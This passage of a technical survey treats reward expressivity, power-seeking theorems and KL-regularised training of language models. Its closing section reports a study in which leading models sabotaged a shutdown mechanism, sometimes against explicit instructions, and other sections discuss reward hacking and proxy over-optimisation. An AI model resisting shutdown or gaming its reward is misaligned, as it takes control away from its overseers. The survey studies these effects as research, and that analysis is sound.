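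Suppose we want the third action in a trajectory to repeat the first. After "stay, stay" the agent is in state 1 and should stay, which requires $r_1 > r_2$. After "switch, switch" it is back in state 1 and should switch, which requires $r_2 > r_1$. A reward machine could express this task by remembering the first action.

Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, mostly with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets were inexpressible. They also give an efficient way to find a suitable reward or show that none exists. For sets of policies, a linear programme finds a reward, if one exists, under which the acceptable policies tie and beat every other policy that differs from one of them in a single action. Checking these neighbours is enough because a corner of a polytope that is at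 least as good as all its neighbours is optimal. The problem becomes NP-hard if the reward may take only finitely many values. A task can also be expressible in each of two environments without any single reward expressing it in both.

Skalse and Abate use a stricter standard, requiring the reward to rank all policies correctly, including random ones, because training seldom finds the best policy. They examine three classes of task.

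In a multi-objective task, the designer has several reward functions and a rule for combining their expected returns. A single Markovian reward can replace them only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Suppose we score the two-state agent by the smaller of its shares of "1 stay" and "2 stay". The unique best point is $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13,0)$, in the middle of an edge, where no linear function has a unique maximum.

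A risk-sensitive task applies a curved function to the total return of each trajectory. Suppose an agent values a total of $x$ at $\sqrt{x}$ and chooses between a sure 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. It prefers the sure 5 if it has earned nothing so far, but the gamble if it has already earned 100. A Markovian reward cannot depend on past earnings. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount rates of at least 1/2, if two Markovian rewards rank all conceivable trajectories the same way, their returns differ only by a scale factor and a constant. The proof relies on trajectories that may be impossible in a given environment. In a tree-shaped environment, where the state reveals the whole history, a Markovian reward can express any transformation of the return.

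A modal task depends on what the agent could do, as in "always be able to return to the start". In any one environment, an ordinary reward can express this task by penalising states from which the agent cannot return, so the polytope and its theorems are unaffected. But unless a task depends only trivially on what the agent could do, no single reward expresses it in every environment. This matters if designers train an agent in a simulation that misrepresents which steps are reversible.

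### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, reply to the counterexamples by working out exactly what a goal must satisfy for this to be true. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories. Four of their five axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard conditions for rational choice:

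- Completeness: any two distributions are comparable, though the agent may be indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: mixing two distributions with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferred.
- Continuity: if one distribution is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, some mixture of the best and worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

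These four guarantee a utility function $u$ on histories. They also guarantee a reward of a kind, since we can reward each step by the amount it adds to $u$. Computing that reward may require the entire history, so a fifth axiom is needed to make it Markovian. In terms of utilities, it requires that adding the same step $t$ in front of two histories $h$ and $k$ changes the difference between them only by a factor:

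$$u(t\cdot h) - u(t\cdot k) = \gamma(t)\,\big(u(h)-u(k)\big), \qquad 0 \le \gamma(t) \le 1.$$

Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms hold exactly when some Markovian reward represents the preference, with a discount rate that may vary from step to step. They also formalised the theorem in the proof checker Lean.

The two tasks violate different axioms. "Exactly once" violates the fifth axiom. A history with one visit to state 2 is better than a history with none, but adding a visit in front of both reverses the order, which would require a negative $\gamma(t)$. "A quarter of the time" violates independence. Under the objective $f$, A and B are equally bad, so independence requires a coin toss between them to be no better than either, but the coin toss is perfect.

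Constrained problems also violate independence. When state 2 is hazardous, A is better than B because B breaks the limit. Mixing each with an equal part of A leaves A unchanged but turns B into D, the best point, which reverses the preference. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that such problems do not always count as goals in their sense.

Their treatment of risk is less convincing. They consider an agent that maximises its average return minus a penalty on the variance. The agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses 0 or 1. With a large enough penalty, it should choose the opposite of what it received, which requires memory. They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and propose adding memory to the state. But a variance penalty also violates independence. With a penalty of three times the variance, a sure 1 is better than a sure 0, yet an even chance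 of 1 or 0 scores −1/4, which is worse than a sure 0. With memory, the agent can follow the best policy, and some reward on the enlarged state will make that policy optimal, but no reward ranks all policies as the penalty does.

The theorem shows which axioms the hypothesis requires, but not that a reasonable goal must satisfy them. Someone who wants a limit on average risk may well reject the independence axiom rather than give up the limit.

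### Comparing ways to state an objective

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 alternatives to Markovian rewards. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of memoryless policies that the other can. Reward machines are more expressive than Markovian rewards. Each of the last five formalisms in this table can express some ranking that the other four cannot.

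| Formalism | What it scores | A limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian reward | expected discounted reward | linear in the occupancy measure |
| Reward machine | expected discounted reward, given the node | the score varies continuously with the policy |
| Linear temporal logic | the probability that a logical formula about the trajectory is true | cannot strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment |
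| Limit average reward | long-run reward per step | ignores differences that occur only early on |
| Regularised reward | expected reward minus a penalty that depends on the action probabilities | cannot express every ranking that the other four can |
| Outer nonlinear reward | a function of the expected return | sees only one number per policy |

The formula "eventually visit state 2" shows why continuity matters. In a two-state environment, an agent that leaves state 1 with any positive probability at each step satisfies the formula with probability one, while an agent that never leaves state 1 satisfies it with probability zero. Because discounted return is continuous in the policy, a reward that scored all the successful agents equally would also give that score to the agent that never leaves.

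A function of the expected return can express thresholds, such as "follow this trajectory with probability at least one half". No expected reward can express them, even if the reward depends on the whole trajectory, because raising the probability further would increase the expected reward. The formalisms at the top of the ordering are so general that Subramani and colleagues doubt anyone could optimise them in practice.

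They also prove that an arbitrary function of the occupancy measure is exactly as expressive as an arbitrary function of the distribution over trajectories. This holds because they consider only memoryless policies, and two memoryless policies with the same occupancy measure produce the same distribution over trajectories. The equivalence fails for agents with memory, as the agent that visits state 2 once and its memoryless counterpart show.

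### Counting histories

The theorems on power-seeking count permutations of rewards, so their results depend on what the rewards can be functions of. Suppose an agent chooses among $b$ actions at each of $T$ steps in a deterministic environment, and its utility can be any function of the whole history of actions and observations. Each first action, including one that shuts the agent down, then leads to $b^{T-1}$ different histories. The histories after shutdown differ in the useless actions that the agent takes afterwards, and the utility function can assign them different values. For any two first actions $a$ and $a'$, swapping the utilities of histories that begin with $a$ and histories that begin with $a'$ turns every utility function that favours $a$ into one that favours $a'$. No first action is therefore favoured overall, so there is no general tendency to avoid shutdown.

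It returns if the utility depends only on what the agent observes. Shutdown then leads to a single history. If every sequence of actions after staying on produces different observations, at least

$$\frac{b^{T-1}}{b^{T-1}+1}$$

of the permutations of any utility function favour staying on, or are indifferent. Turner drew both conclusions when he extended his theorems beyond MDPs.

For example, suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at each of 11 steps, and a screen shows the latest button pressed. If the agent presses the left button at the first step, the screen goes blank permanently. The table assumes that no two outcomes have the same utility.

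| What the utility depends on | Outcomes after shutdown | Outcomes after staying on | Permutations that favour staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| every button and every screen | 1,024 | 1,024 | 50% |
| every screen | 1 | 1,024 | 99.9% |
| the last screen only | 1 | 2 | 67% |

If an agent maximises its average reward and stays in its final state forever, an ordinary reward on states gives a result like the one in the last row. Letting rewards depend on the history of observations therefore makes the tendency much stronger, but letting them also depend on every action removes the tendency.

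This complicates the remedy of adding memory to the state. A log of past actions makes any history-dependent reward over a fixed number of steps Markovian and restores the polytope, without changing what the agent can do. But it moves the example from the second row to the first, because the permutations now include goals that depend on which dead buttons the agent presses. As with Dreamland, the count depends on which outcomes we treat as different.

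The first row gives little reassurance, because few goals about the world would distinguish between button presses that have no effect. It is more relevant to agents whose goals concern their own conduct, such as following a procedure. The 99.9% in the second row gives every permutation equal weight, so it is not a probability.

Objectives that are nonlinear in the occupancy measure cause less trouble, because linearity is not needed to prove that at least as many relabellings of the objective favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. The best point may lie between corners, so the larger set must contain a relabelled copy of the whole smaller set. If both sets are convex, a relabelled copy of the smaller set's corners is still enough.

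### Inferring a reward that has memory

An observer who wrongly assumes a Markovian reward will misread the agent that visits state 2 once. The agent's occupancy measure lies inside the edge AC, so under a Markovian reward it can be optimal only if A and C tie. The observer concludes that the agent is indifferent between staying in state 1 forever and alternating forever, although both would fail its task. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, report that in earlier tests, agents trained on rewards inferred this way often earned nothing.

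Topper and colleagues infer a reward machine instead. They assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator and record the events that precede each of its actions. For any candidate machine, these events determine the current node, so they can calculate the likelihood of the demonstrator's actions in the enlarged MDP. They then use random search to look for the most plausible machine. In three gridworlds, agents trained on the inferred machines did at least as well as the noisy demonstrators. In the hardest, where one coffee machine makes stronger coffee worth twice as much, the agent earned 2.0 on average and the demonstrator 1.37.

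The search requires the number of nodes and the possible reward values in advance. Even then, with two kinds of event and two reward values, there are 46,656 candidate machines with three nodes and about 16.8 million with four, if we count relabelled copies separately.

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, determine what an ideal observer could learn from knowing how a maximum-entropy agent acts in each state after each sequence of events, without seeing rewards or nodes. If the agent acts differently in the same state after two sequences, those sequences must lead to different nodes. A solver looks for the smallest machine that satisfies all these constraints, and ordinary IRL on the enlarged MDP then gives the rewards.

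If the true machine has at most $u$ nodes, sequences of length $|\mathcal{S}|u^2$ are enough to find a machine that produces the same behaviour. This is because two candidate machines running side by side in the environment have at most $|\mathcal{S}|u^2$ joint states, so any longer sequence must repeat one, and cutting out the loop gives a shorter sequence that ends in the same joint state. The bound can be much larger than necessary. For an agent that patrols four rooms in order on a grid of 16 squares, the bound for a four-node machine is 256 steps, but six steps were enough to recover the machine up to the names of its nodes.

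Some ambiguity remains however long the observer watches. The potentials are now defined on pairs of states and nodes. In the original two-state MDP, a maximum-entropy agent's behaviour leaves two of the four reward numbers free. In the enlarged MDP with the visit counter, it leaves five of the ten free. Requiring the reward to depend only on the node and the event can remove some of this ambiguity.

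The structure of the machine may be ambiguous as well. In one test by Shehab and colleagues, a robot had to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another while avoiding a third. Success earned a reward of 1 at every later step, and failure earned no further reward. After either outcome the robot's actions could not change its reward, so it acted at random, and its behaviour looked the same in both cases. More than 1,000 four-node machines fitted the data. With a limit of three nodes, only one did, up to renaming, and it was smaller than the true machine. Such a machine reproduces the robot's behaviour in the environment where it was observed, but is not guaranteed to do so in others.

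In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) drop the assumption that the observer knows which events matter. They show what trajectory data is then sufficient to infer the reward machine, and let the observer ask how the agent would continue particular trajectories. Every version still needs a limit on memory, because if every history could have its own node, the agent's behavior after one history would reveal nothing about what it wanted after another.

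## What survives for language models

A language model's state is everything written so far, so it already includes the record of the past that a reward machine would add. This makes the geometry of text generation much simpler than that of most MDPs, and several of the theorems become almost trivial. Whether trained models behave as the theorems describe depends mostly on how training works, which researchers have measured in some detail since 2025.

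### The simplex of texts

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a token-level MDP. The state is the prompt followed by the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and each transition appends that token to the text. The network is the policy. In most training setups the model gets a single reward when it finishes the text. Texts have a maximum length, so the discount rate can be 1.

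Only one sequence of choices leads to a given text $y = (y_1, \ldots, y_T)$, so for a fixed prompt its probability is a product:

$$\pi(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}).$$

Conversely, for any distribution $q$ over finished texts, there is a policy that produces it. Let $q(\text{prefix})$ be the total probability of the finished texts that begin with that prefix. After each prefix, the policy chooses each possible next token with probability $q(\text{prefix and token})/q(\text{prefix})$. When we multiply these fractions along a finished text $y$, everything cancels except $q(y)$.

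The attainable distributions therefore form a simplex, a polytope in which every point is a weighted average of the corners in exactly one way. (A triangle is a simplex, but a square is not.) Each corner corresponds to a policy that always writes the same text. The occupancy polytope is this simplex in different coordinates, because the chance of visiting a prefix and then choosing a token is the total probability of the texts that begin with that prefix and token.

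With two tokens and texts of exactly three tokens, there are 7 states and 128 deterministic policies but only 8 texts, so the polytope has 8 corners. Its dimension is 7, matching the general formula $|\mathcal{S}|(|\mathcal{A}|-1)$. With 50,000 tokens and texts of 100 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ corners. Each prompt has its own simplex, and an unrestricted policy's point in one simplex does not constrain its point in any other.

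The transition dynamics don't affect the shape of the simplex of texts. In the two-state example, they set the angles of the triangle, which determined how often each corner was optimal. In the simplex, the normal cone of a text is the set of rewards that score it highest, and any set of texts can be the optimal set.

### What this does to the theorems

For language models, the theorem that some optimal policy is deterministic follows from the fact that a finite list of numbers has a largest member. A model can maximise reward by writing the same highest-scoring text every time, and dynamic programming is only a way of finding that text.

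Rewards can depend on history because the final state contains the whole text. An ordinary reward can therefore express "mention the price exactly once", but still not "answer in French a quarter of the time", which concerns the distribution over texts.

The power-seeking theorem loses most of its content for language models. Any permutation of the texts maps the simplex to itself, so the theorem reduces to counting texts. If all texts have the same length, every first token leads to equally many, and counting gives none of them an advantage. The same happens when an agent's goals can depend on its whole history. If the model can instead write up to three tokens from the two-token vocabulary and stop at any point, there are 15 possible texts, including the empty one. Stopping immediately is then best for one fifteenth of the permutations of any 15 different rewards. This shows a tendency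 to write something, but not to resist shutdown, because a sentence that accepts shutdown and one that refuses it are each a single corner of the simplex.

When inferring rewards, the main ambiguity is how a text's total reward is divided among its tokens. In the example with texts of exactly three tokens, 14 token rewards determine 8 totals. The token rewards can change in six independent ways without changing any total, and in a seventh that adds the same constant to every total. These seven dimensions equal the number of states, and potential shaping has one potential for each state.

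The theorem on unhackable rewards still applies to language models. Suppose three texts have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a reward model scores them 1.5, 2 and 0, which preserves their order but not their spacing. A policy that writes the second text 60% of the time and the third 40% of the time has a true reward of 1.2, which is higher than the 1 earned by always writing the first. But the reward model gives the mixed policy a lower score, 1.2 against 1.5. For a single prompt, the only non-constant proxies that avoid every such reversal are positive multiples of the true reward plus a constant.

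### The KL-regularised optimum

Developers often do not maximise the reward alone. They add KL regularisation, a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. For one prompt the objective is

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\Big[R(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big].$$

Here $\beta$ is the size of the penalty, so a small $\beta$ means strong optimisation. (In the earlier models of noisy demonstrators, $\beta$ had the opposite role.) Brown, Wells and colleagues point out in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) that the objective is the same whether we apply the penalty to the whole text or to each token in turn, provided the discount rate is 1.

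To find the best policy, reweight the reference by $\exp(R/\beta)$:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{R(y')/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $R(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. If we substitute this into the objective, the reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)} .$$

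The last sum is the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum.

Suppose a prompt has three completions with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and rewards 1, 2 and 0. The last column gives the entropy, which measures how spread out the distribution is.

| $\beta$ | First | Second | Third | Expected reward | Entropy |
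|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 1.33 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 1.53 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | almost 0 | 2.00 | 0.001 |

As $\beta$ falls, the optimum moves along a smooth curve towards the second corner but never reaches it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves the general result that if the reference policy gives every option a positive probability, so does the optimum. Regularisation therefore rules out a deterministic optimum, though at $\beta = 0.1$ the model writes something other than the second completion only about once in 13,000 attempts.

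The formula gives the odds between two texts as their reference odds multiplied by $\exp$ of the reward difference over $\beta$, so texts with the same reward keep their reference odds however small $\beta$ is. Without the penalty, every mixture of the texts tied for the highest reward is optimal, and these mixtures form a face of the simplex. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the penalized optimum approaches the point on that face that keeps the reference odds.

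*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain why models trained with a KL penalty still lose variety. With a coefficient of 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward text by about 22,000. A rare correct answer that earns the same reward as a common one stays just as rare relative to it. The proposed remedy, described on the project's 2026 page, is to raise the reward of good but rare texts. If our first two completions were equally good, adding $0.51\beta$ to the reward of the second would make them equally likely.

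### Getting the reward back

The same formula runs backwards. An observer who knows the optimal policy, the reference policy and $\beta$ can calculate

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = R(y) - \beta\log Z$$

for every text. The unknown term $\beta\log Z$ is the same for all completions of a prompt. In the row with $\beta = 1$, the left side is −0.33, 0.67 and −1.33, and adding 1.33 to each gives back the rewards 1, 2 and 0. An optimal model without the penalty would reveal only that the second completion was best. This is the identifiability result for maximum-entropy agents again, with the reference policy in place of a uniform one.

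The observer needs the right reference. At $\beta = 2$ the model writes the first completion slightly more often than the second because it already did so before training. An observer who assumed a uniform reference would wrongly conclude that the first completion had the higher reward. Getting $\beta$ wrong only rescales the inferred rewards, as with noisy demonstrators.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this formula for training. Standard RLHF first fits a separate reward model, and DPO skips that step. It assumes that the log-odds of preferring $y^+$ to $y^-$ equal the difference in their rewards, and the constant cancels from that difference when both texts answer the same prompt. The loss for one comparison is

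$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Minimising the loss adjusts the language model until its own probability ratios fit the comparisons. Brown and colleagues apply the same inversion to single tokens, which gives the value of each next token up to a constant that depends only on the prefix.

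### Rewards inferred from trained models

An auditor would like to run this calculation on a finished model to infer what training rewarded. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, tried to infer such rewards for models whose training reward was known. They trained four small models, with 135 million to 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward and a KL penalty. For each model they collected 20,000 pairs of completions, one from before training and one from after, and fitted a reward function to score the post-training completion higher. Their own method gives extra weight to "failures", pairs that the current reward function ranks wrongly or scores almost equally.

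The results for the 410-million-parameter model depend on the measure. The table shows the maximum-entropy versions. The first score measures how well the inferred reward separates toxic from non-toxic text, where 1 is perfect. The second measures the inferred reward's distance from the true reward after removing constants and scale, where lower is better.

| Method | Separation | Distance from true reward |
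|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight on failures, found from true labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Extra weight on failures, found without labels | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The best classifier was the furthest from the true reward. (According to the paper's text, the method without labels had the smallest distance, but the paper's own table contradicts this.) A reward can sort texts into good and bad almost perfectly and still be wrong about how good or bad they are. When Patel and colleagues trained a new model on each kind of reward, about 9% of its outputs were toxic with the standard inferred reward, 6% with theirs, and 4% with the true reward.

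This experiment illustrates the ambiguity of inferred rewards, but it doesn't test the identifiability theorem, because the fitted reward uses only which model produced each completion, not the exact probabilities that the theorem uses. Patel and colleagues had both models and the classifier, so they could have tested the theorem directly by plotting the log of the ratio of the two models' probabilities against the classifier's score for many completions of one prompt. At the regularised optimum, the points lie on a straight line with slope $1/\beta$, so their scatter around that line would show how far from the optimum training had stopped.

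Human comparisons can also leave more than a constant undetermined. The standard Bradley–Terry model of comparisons fixes the amount of noise, which fixes the scale of the reward. Some newer reward models let the noise vary to represent disagreement between people, giving each text a mean score $r$ and a standard deviation $s$. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that comparisons then cannot fix the scale, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation changes no preference.

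Their solution is to also ask whether each text's quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a text passes the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time. Its mean quality must be 1. Since 84% of a normal distribution lies above the point one standard deviation below the mean, that point must be 0, and the standard deviation must be 1. In the experiments, other reward models or language models supplied these labels, so the recovered scale is only as meaningful as the scale those models use.

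Sometimes there is no true reward function to recover. Suppose people together prefer text A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each preference implies a reward difference of $\log 2$, but differences around a cycle must add up to zero, so no reward fits all three. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that a reward model can hide such a cycle by failing to distinguish two of the texts, but it then wrongly predicts a tie between them. A more detailed representation loses less information but exposes more cycles that no reward can fit. On three datasets of human preferences, the total error was often smallest at an intermediate level of detail, and Dong and colleagues prove a similar result for DPO. The theorems in earlier sections all assume a true reward function, so they don't apply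 to pooled preferences with cycles.

### Shared weights and unfamiliar wording

The simplex describes a model that can set the probability of every text separately. A real network has perhaps a trillion adjustable numbers, far fewer than $10^{470}$, and each one affects many texts. The distributions it can reach form a thin curved surface inside the simplex, like the curve of the blind agent without memory. For example, a model that had to use the same token probabilities at every position could not write "aa" half the time and "bb" the other half without also writing "ab". Such a surface contains no open set of the simplex, so the theorem on unhackable rewards doesn't apply to it as stated.

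Shared weights also determine how a model generalises to new texts, which the recovery formula does not cover. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of computing a reward from the same network. An implicit reward model uses the probability ratio, as DPO does. An explicit one adds a layer that turns the network's internal representation of the text into a score.

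In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit models to prefer agreement. Both learnt the training answers perfectly. On paraphrases of those answers, the explicit models were right every time and the implicit models about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. Implicit models score answers using probabilities, which must sum to one, so making one wording more likely can take probability from another wording with the same meaning. An explicit model has no such constraint and can score both highly.

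Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters on general chat. Averaged over the six models, the gap in accuracy was smaller on realistic data, and it reversed when the subject changed.

| Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| New examples of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same examples, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

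Razin and colleagues ruled out one explanation, that an implicit reward model has to generate good texts as well as recognise them. They used a task in which the model judges whether a route through a graph visits every point once and returns to its start. The implicit models judged 99.3% of test pairs correctly but produced no correct routes. This is possible because the implicit reward depends on a probability ratio, so a text whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion gets a high reward, though the model will almost never write it.

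All of this is consistent with the identifiability theorem, which assumes that we know the optimal probability of every text. In practice, a finite set of comparisons doesn't constrain the probabilities of most texts, so those probabilities depend on the network's architecture.

### Stopping short of the optimum

Training may also fail to reach $\pi^*$. In online DPO, the model repeatedly writes two answers, gets a judgement on which is better, and updates. Xie and colleagues prove that this can fail with only two possible answers. If the reference policy almost never gives the better one, the model may not try it for a very long time. For some reference policies, with a probability that doesn't shrink with $\beta$, the model remains at least 1/8 below the best value of the objective for

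$$\tfrac12 \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{8\beta}\Big)$$

rounds, which is about 134,000 rounds at $\beta = 0.01$. The weaker the penalty, the further the optimum can lie from the reference policy and the longer the search may take. Their own algorithm adds a bonus for exploring.

A run without a penalty can look regularised if it stops early. Suppose each text has its own adjustable score, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these scores. Under natural policy gradient, an idealised training method, each score changes at a rate proportional to the text's advantage, which is its reward minus the current average. After training time $t$, the policy is the reference reweighted by $\exp(tR)$, which is exactly the regularised optimum for $\beta = 1/t$. The rows of the earlier table could therefore also be snapshots of one unpenalised run.

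### Entropy collapse

The theorem on determinism might suggest that training on reward will remove a model's randomness, and in practice it often does. Researchers call this entropy collapse. The main evidence comes from models trained to reason on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models from four families, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, for 2,400 steps each, without a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 steps. By step 800, both figures were above 90%. Performance $R$ and entropy $H$ closely fit the curve $R = -a\,e^{H} + b$, which implies a performance ceiling of $b - a$ when entropy reaches zero. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted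 performance over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. Cui and colleagues caution that other studies have seen different patterns.

Collapse also occurs in agents. The entropy of a search agent in *What Broke & Why* (2026) fell from about 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and the agent stopped exploring. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a common side effect in which models become more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts.

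*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the objective itself pushes the model towards mode collapse and that a KL penalty only opposes this push. This is right when one text has a higher reward than all others, as the last row of the earlier table shows. But on checkable problems every correct answer usually gets the same reward, so maximising reward does not require the model to settle on one of them.

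The update rule can still favour one of two equally good completions. Suppose our first two completions are both correct, with reward 1, and the third is wrong, with reward 0. The average reward under the reference policy is 0.8, so both correct completions have an advantage of 0.2. Ordinary policy gradient changes each completion's score in proportion to its probability times its advantage, which is 0.10 for the first and 0.06 for the second. The first completion, which was already more common, therefore becomes more likely relative to the second.

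Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) analyse this effect in general in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*. They mention that a finite MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, but trace the loss of entropy to the updates. Entropy falls when high-advantage tokens are already likely under the model, and rises when they are unlikely. Early in training, a competent model's high-probability choices are mostly right, so entropy falls quickly.

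Two details of training support their account, because they affect entropy without changing which policy is optimal. The first is that many algorithms limit how much a token's probability may change in a single batch of updates, for example to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that raising the upper limit to 1.28 stopped the collapse and increased entropy, because rare but successful tokens could then grow faster. The second is numerical precision. Petrenko and colleagues found that rounding numbers to a common 16-bit format has the opposite effect, because rounding errors make probabilities appear to hit the upper limit too early.

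The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Jin and colleagues, who trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a bonus for randomness that switched on whenever entropy fell too low. This held entropy near its initial level, while accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition kept rising and ended above that of the model whose entropy collapsed. Better performance therefore doesn't require lower entropy, at least for this model. Entropy collapse resembles the conclusion of the theorem on determinism, but these experiments suggest that it has a different cause.

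### When the reward model is wrong

The regularised optimum gives a simple account of over-optimisation, in which a policy keeps improving under a reward model while its true reward falls. Write $t = 1/\beta$, so that optimisation gets stronger as $t$ grows, and let $U$ be the true reward. Differentiating the formula for $\pi^*$ gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U] = \operatorname{Cov}_{\pi^*}(R, U).$$

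Optimising the proxy raises the true reward as long as the two are positively correlated among the texts the model currently writes. Laidlaw et al. define reward hacking using the same correlation, measured under the base policy. As optimisation continues, the model writes different texts and the correlation can change sign.

Suppose the three completions have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, while the proxy rewards are still 1, 2 and 0. The reward model correctly ranks the third completion last but reverses the other two. The true reward starts at 1.30, rises to 1.34 at $\beta = 2$ as the third completion becomes rarer, and then falls to 1.31 at $\beta = 1$ and 1.00 at $\beta = 0.1$. The steepest path that Karwowski's group studied has a sharp corner. It first removes the third completion, which raises the true reward to 1.50, and then turns along the edge towards the second completion, which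 lowers it to 1.00. A KL penalty replaces the corner with a smooth curve, so the true reward can start falling before the path reaches any boundary.

In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured over-optimisation by using one large reward model in place of human judgement and training smaller proxies on its labels. As Dong and colleagues note, the proxy and true scores diverged along smooth curves as optimisation increased. This result fits the covariance formula, but it is weak evidence for the geometric explanation because almost any imperfect proxy would produce a similar curve. Testing that explanation properly would require estimating the angle between the two rewards in advance and checking whether it predicts where the true score peaks.

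### Tools and shutdown

Once a model uses tools, the distributions over transcripts that it can attain no longer fill the simplex. When it runs a program or searches the web, the environment adds tokens that the model didn't choose. Petrenko and colleagues note that these may come from a process the model cannot observe. Suppose a model can answer immediately or run a test that passes or fails with equal probability. There are three possible transcripts, but the model controls only how often it runs the test. The attainable distributions form a line segment inside the triangle of all distributions over the three transcripts, from "always answer" to an even mixture of "pass" and "fail".

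The dynamics and hidden state matter again. A model that can read its whole transcript is an agent with memory in a POMDP, so some optimal policy is still deterministic. If the transcript grows longer than the model can read, the model loses part of that memory, and its feasible set can be curved, as it can for a memoryless agent.

This is the only setting in which a model can prevent shutdown rather than just write about it. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) tested models on a simple task in an environment with a mechanism that would shut them down before they finished. Several leading models of that year, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the mechanism even when told not to, in some cases up to 97% of the time. The rate depended on how clear the instruction to allow shutdown was and on whether the prompt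 hinted at self-preservation. Surprisingly, models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it came from the user.

These results resemble the conclusion of the power-seeking theorems but don't test them, because the experimenters changed the wording and not the number of options. Counting outcomes also doesn't predict the large effect of wording. A simpler explanation is that models have learnt to finish tasks because training rewards it, and removing an obstacle helps them do that whether or not most other goals would favour it. To test Krakovna and Kramar's version of the theorem, experimenters would have to keep the prompt fixed, vary the number of things the model could do after avoiding shutdown, and see whether sabotage became more common.
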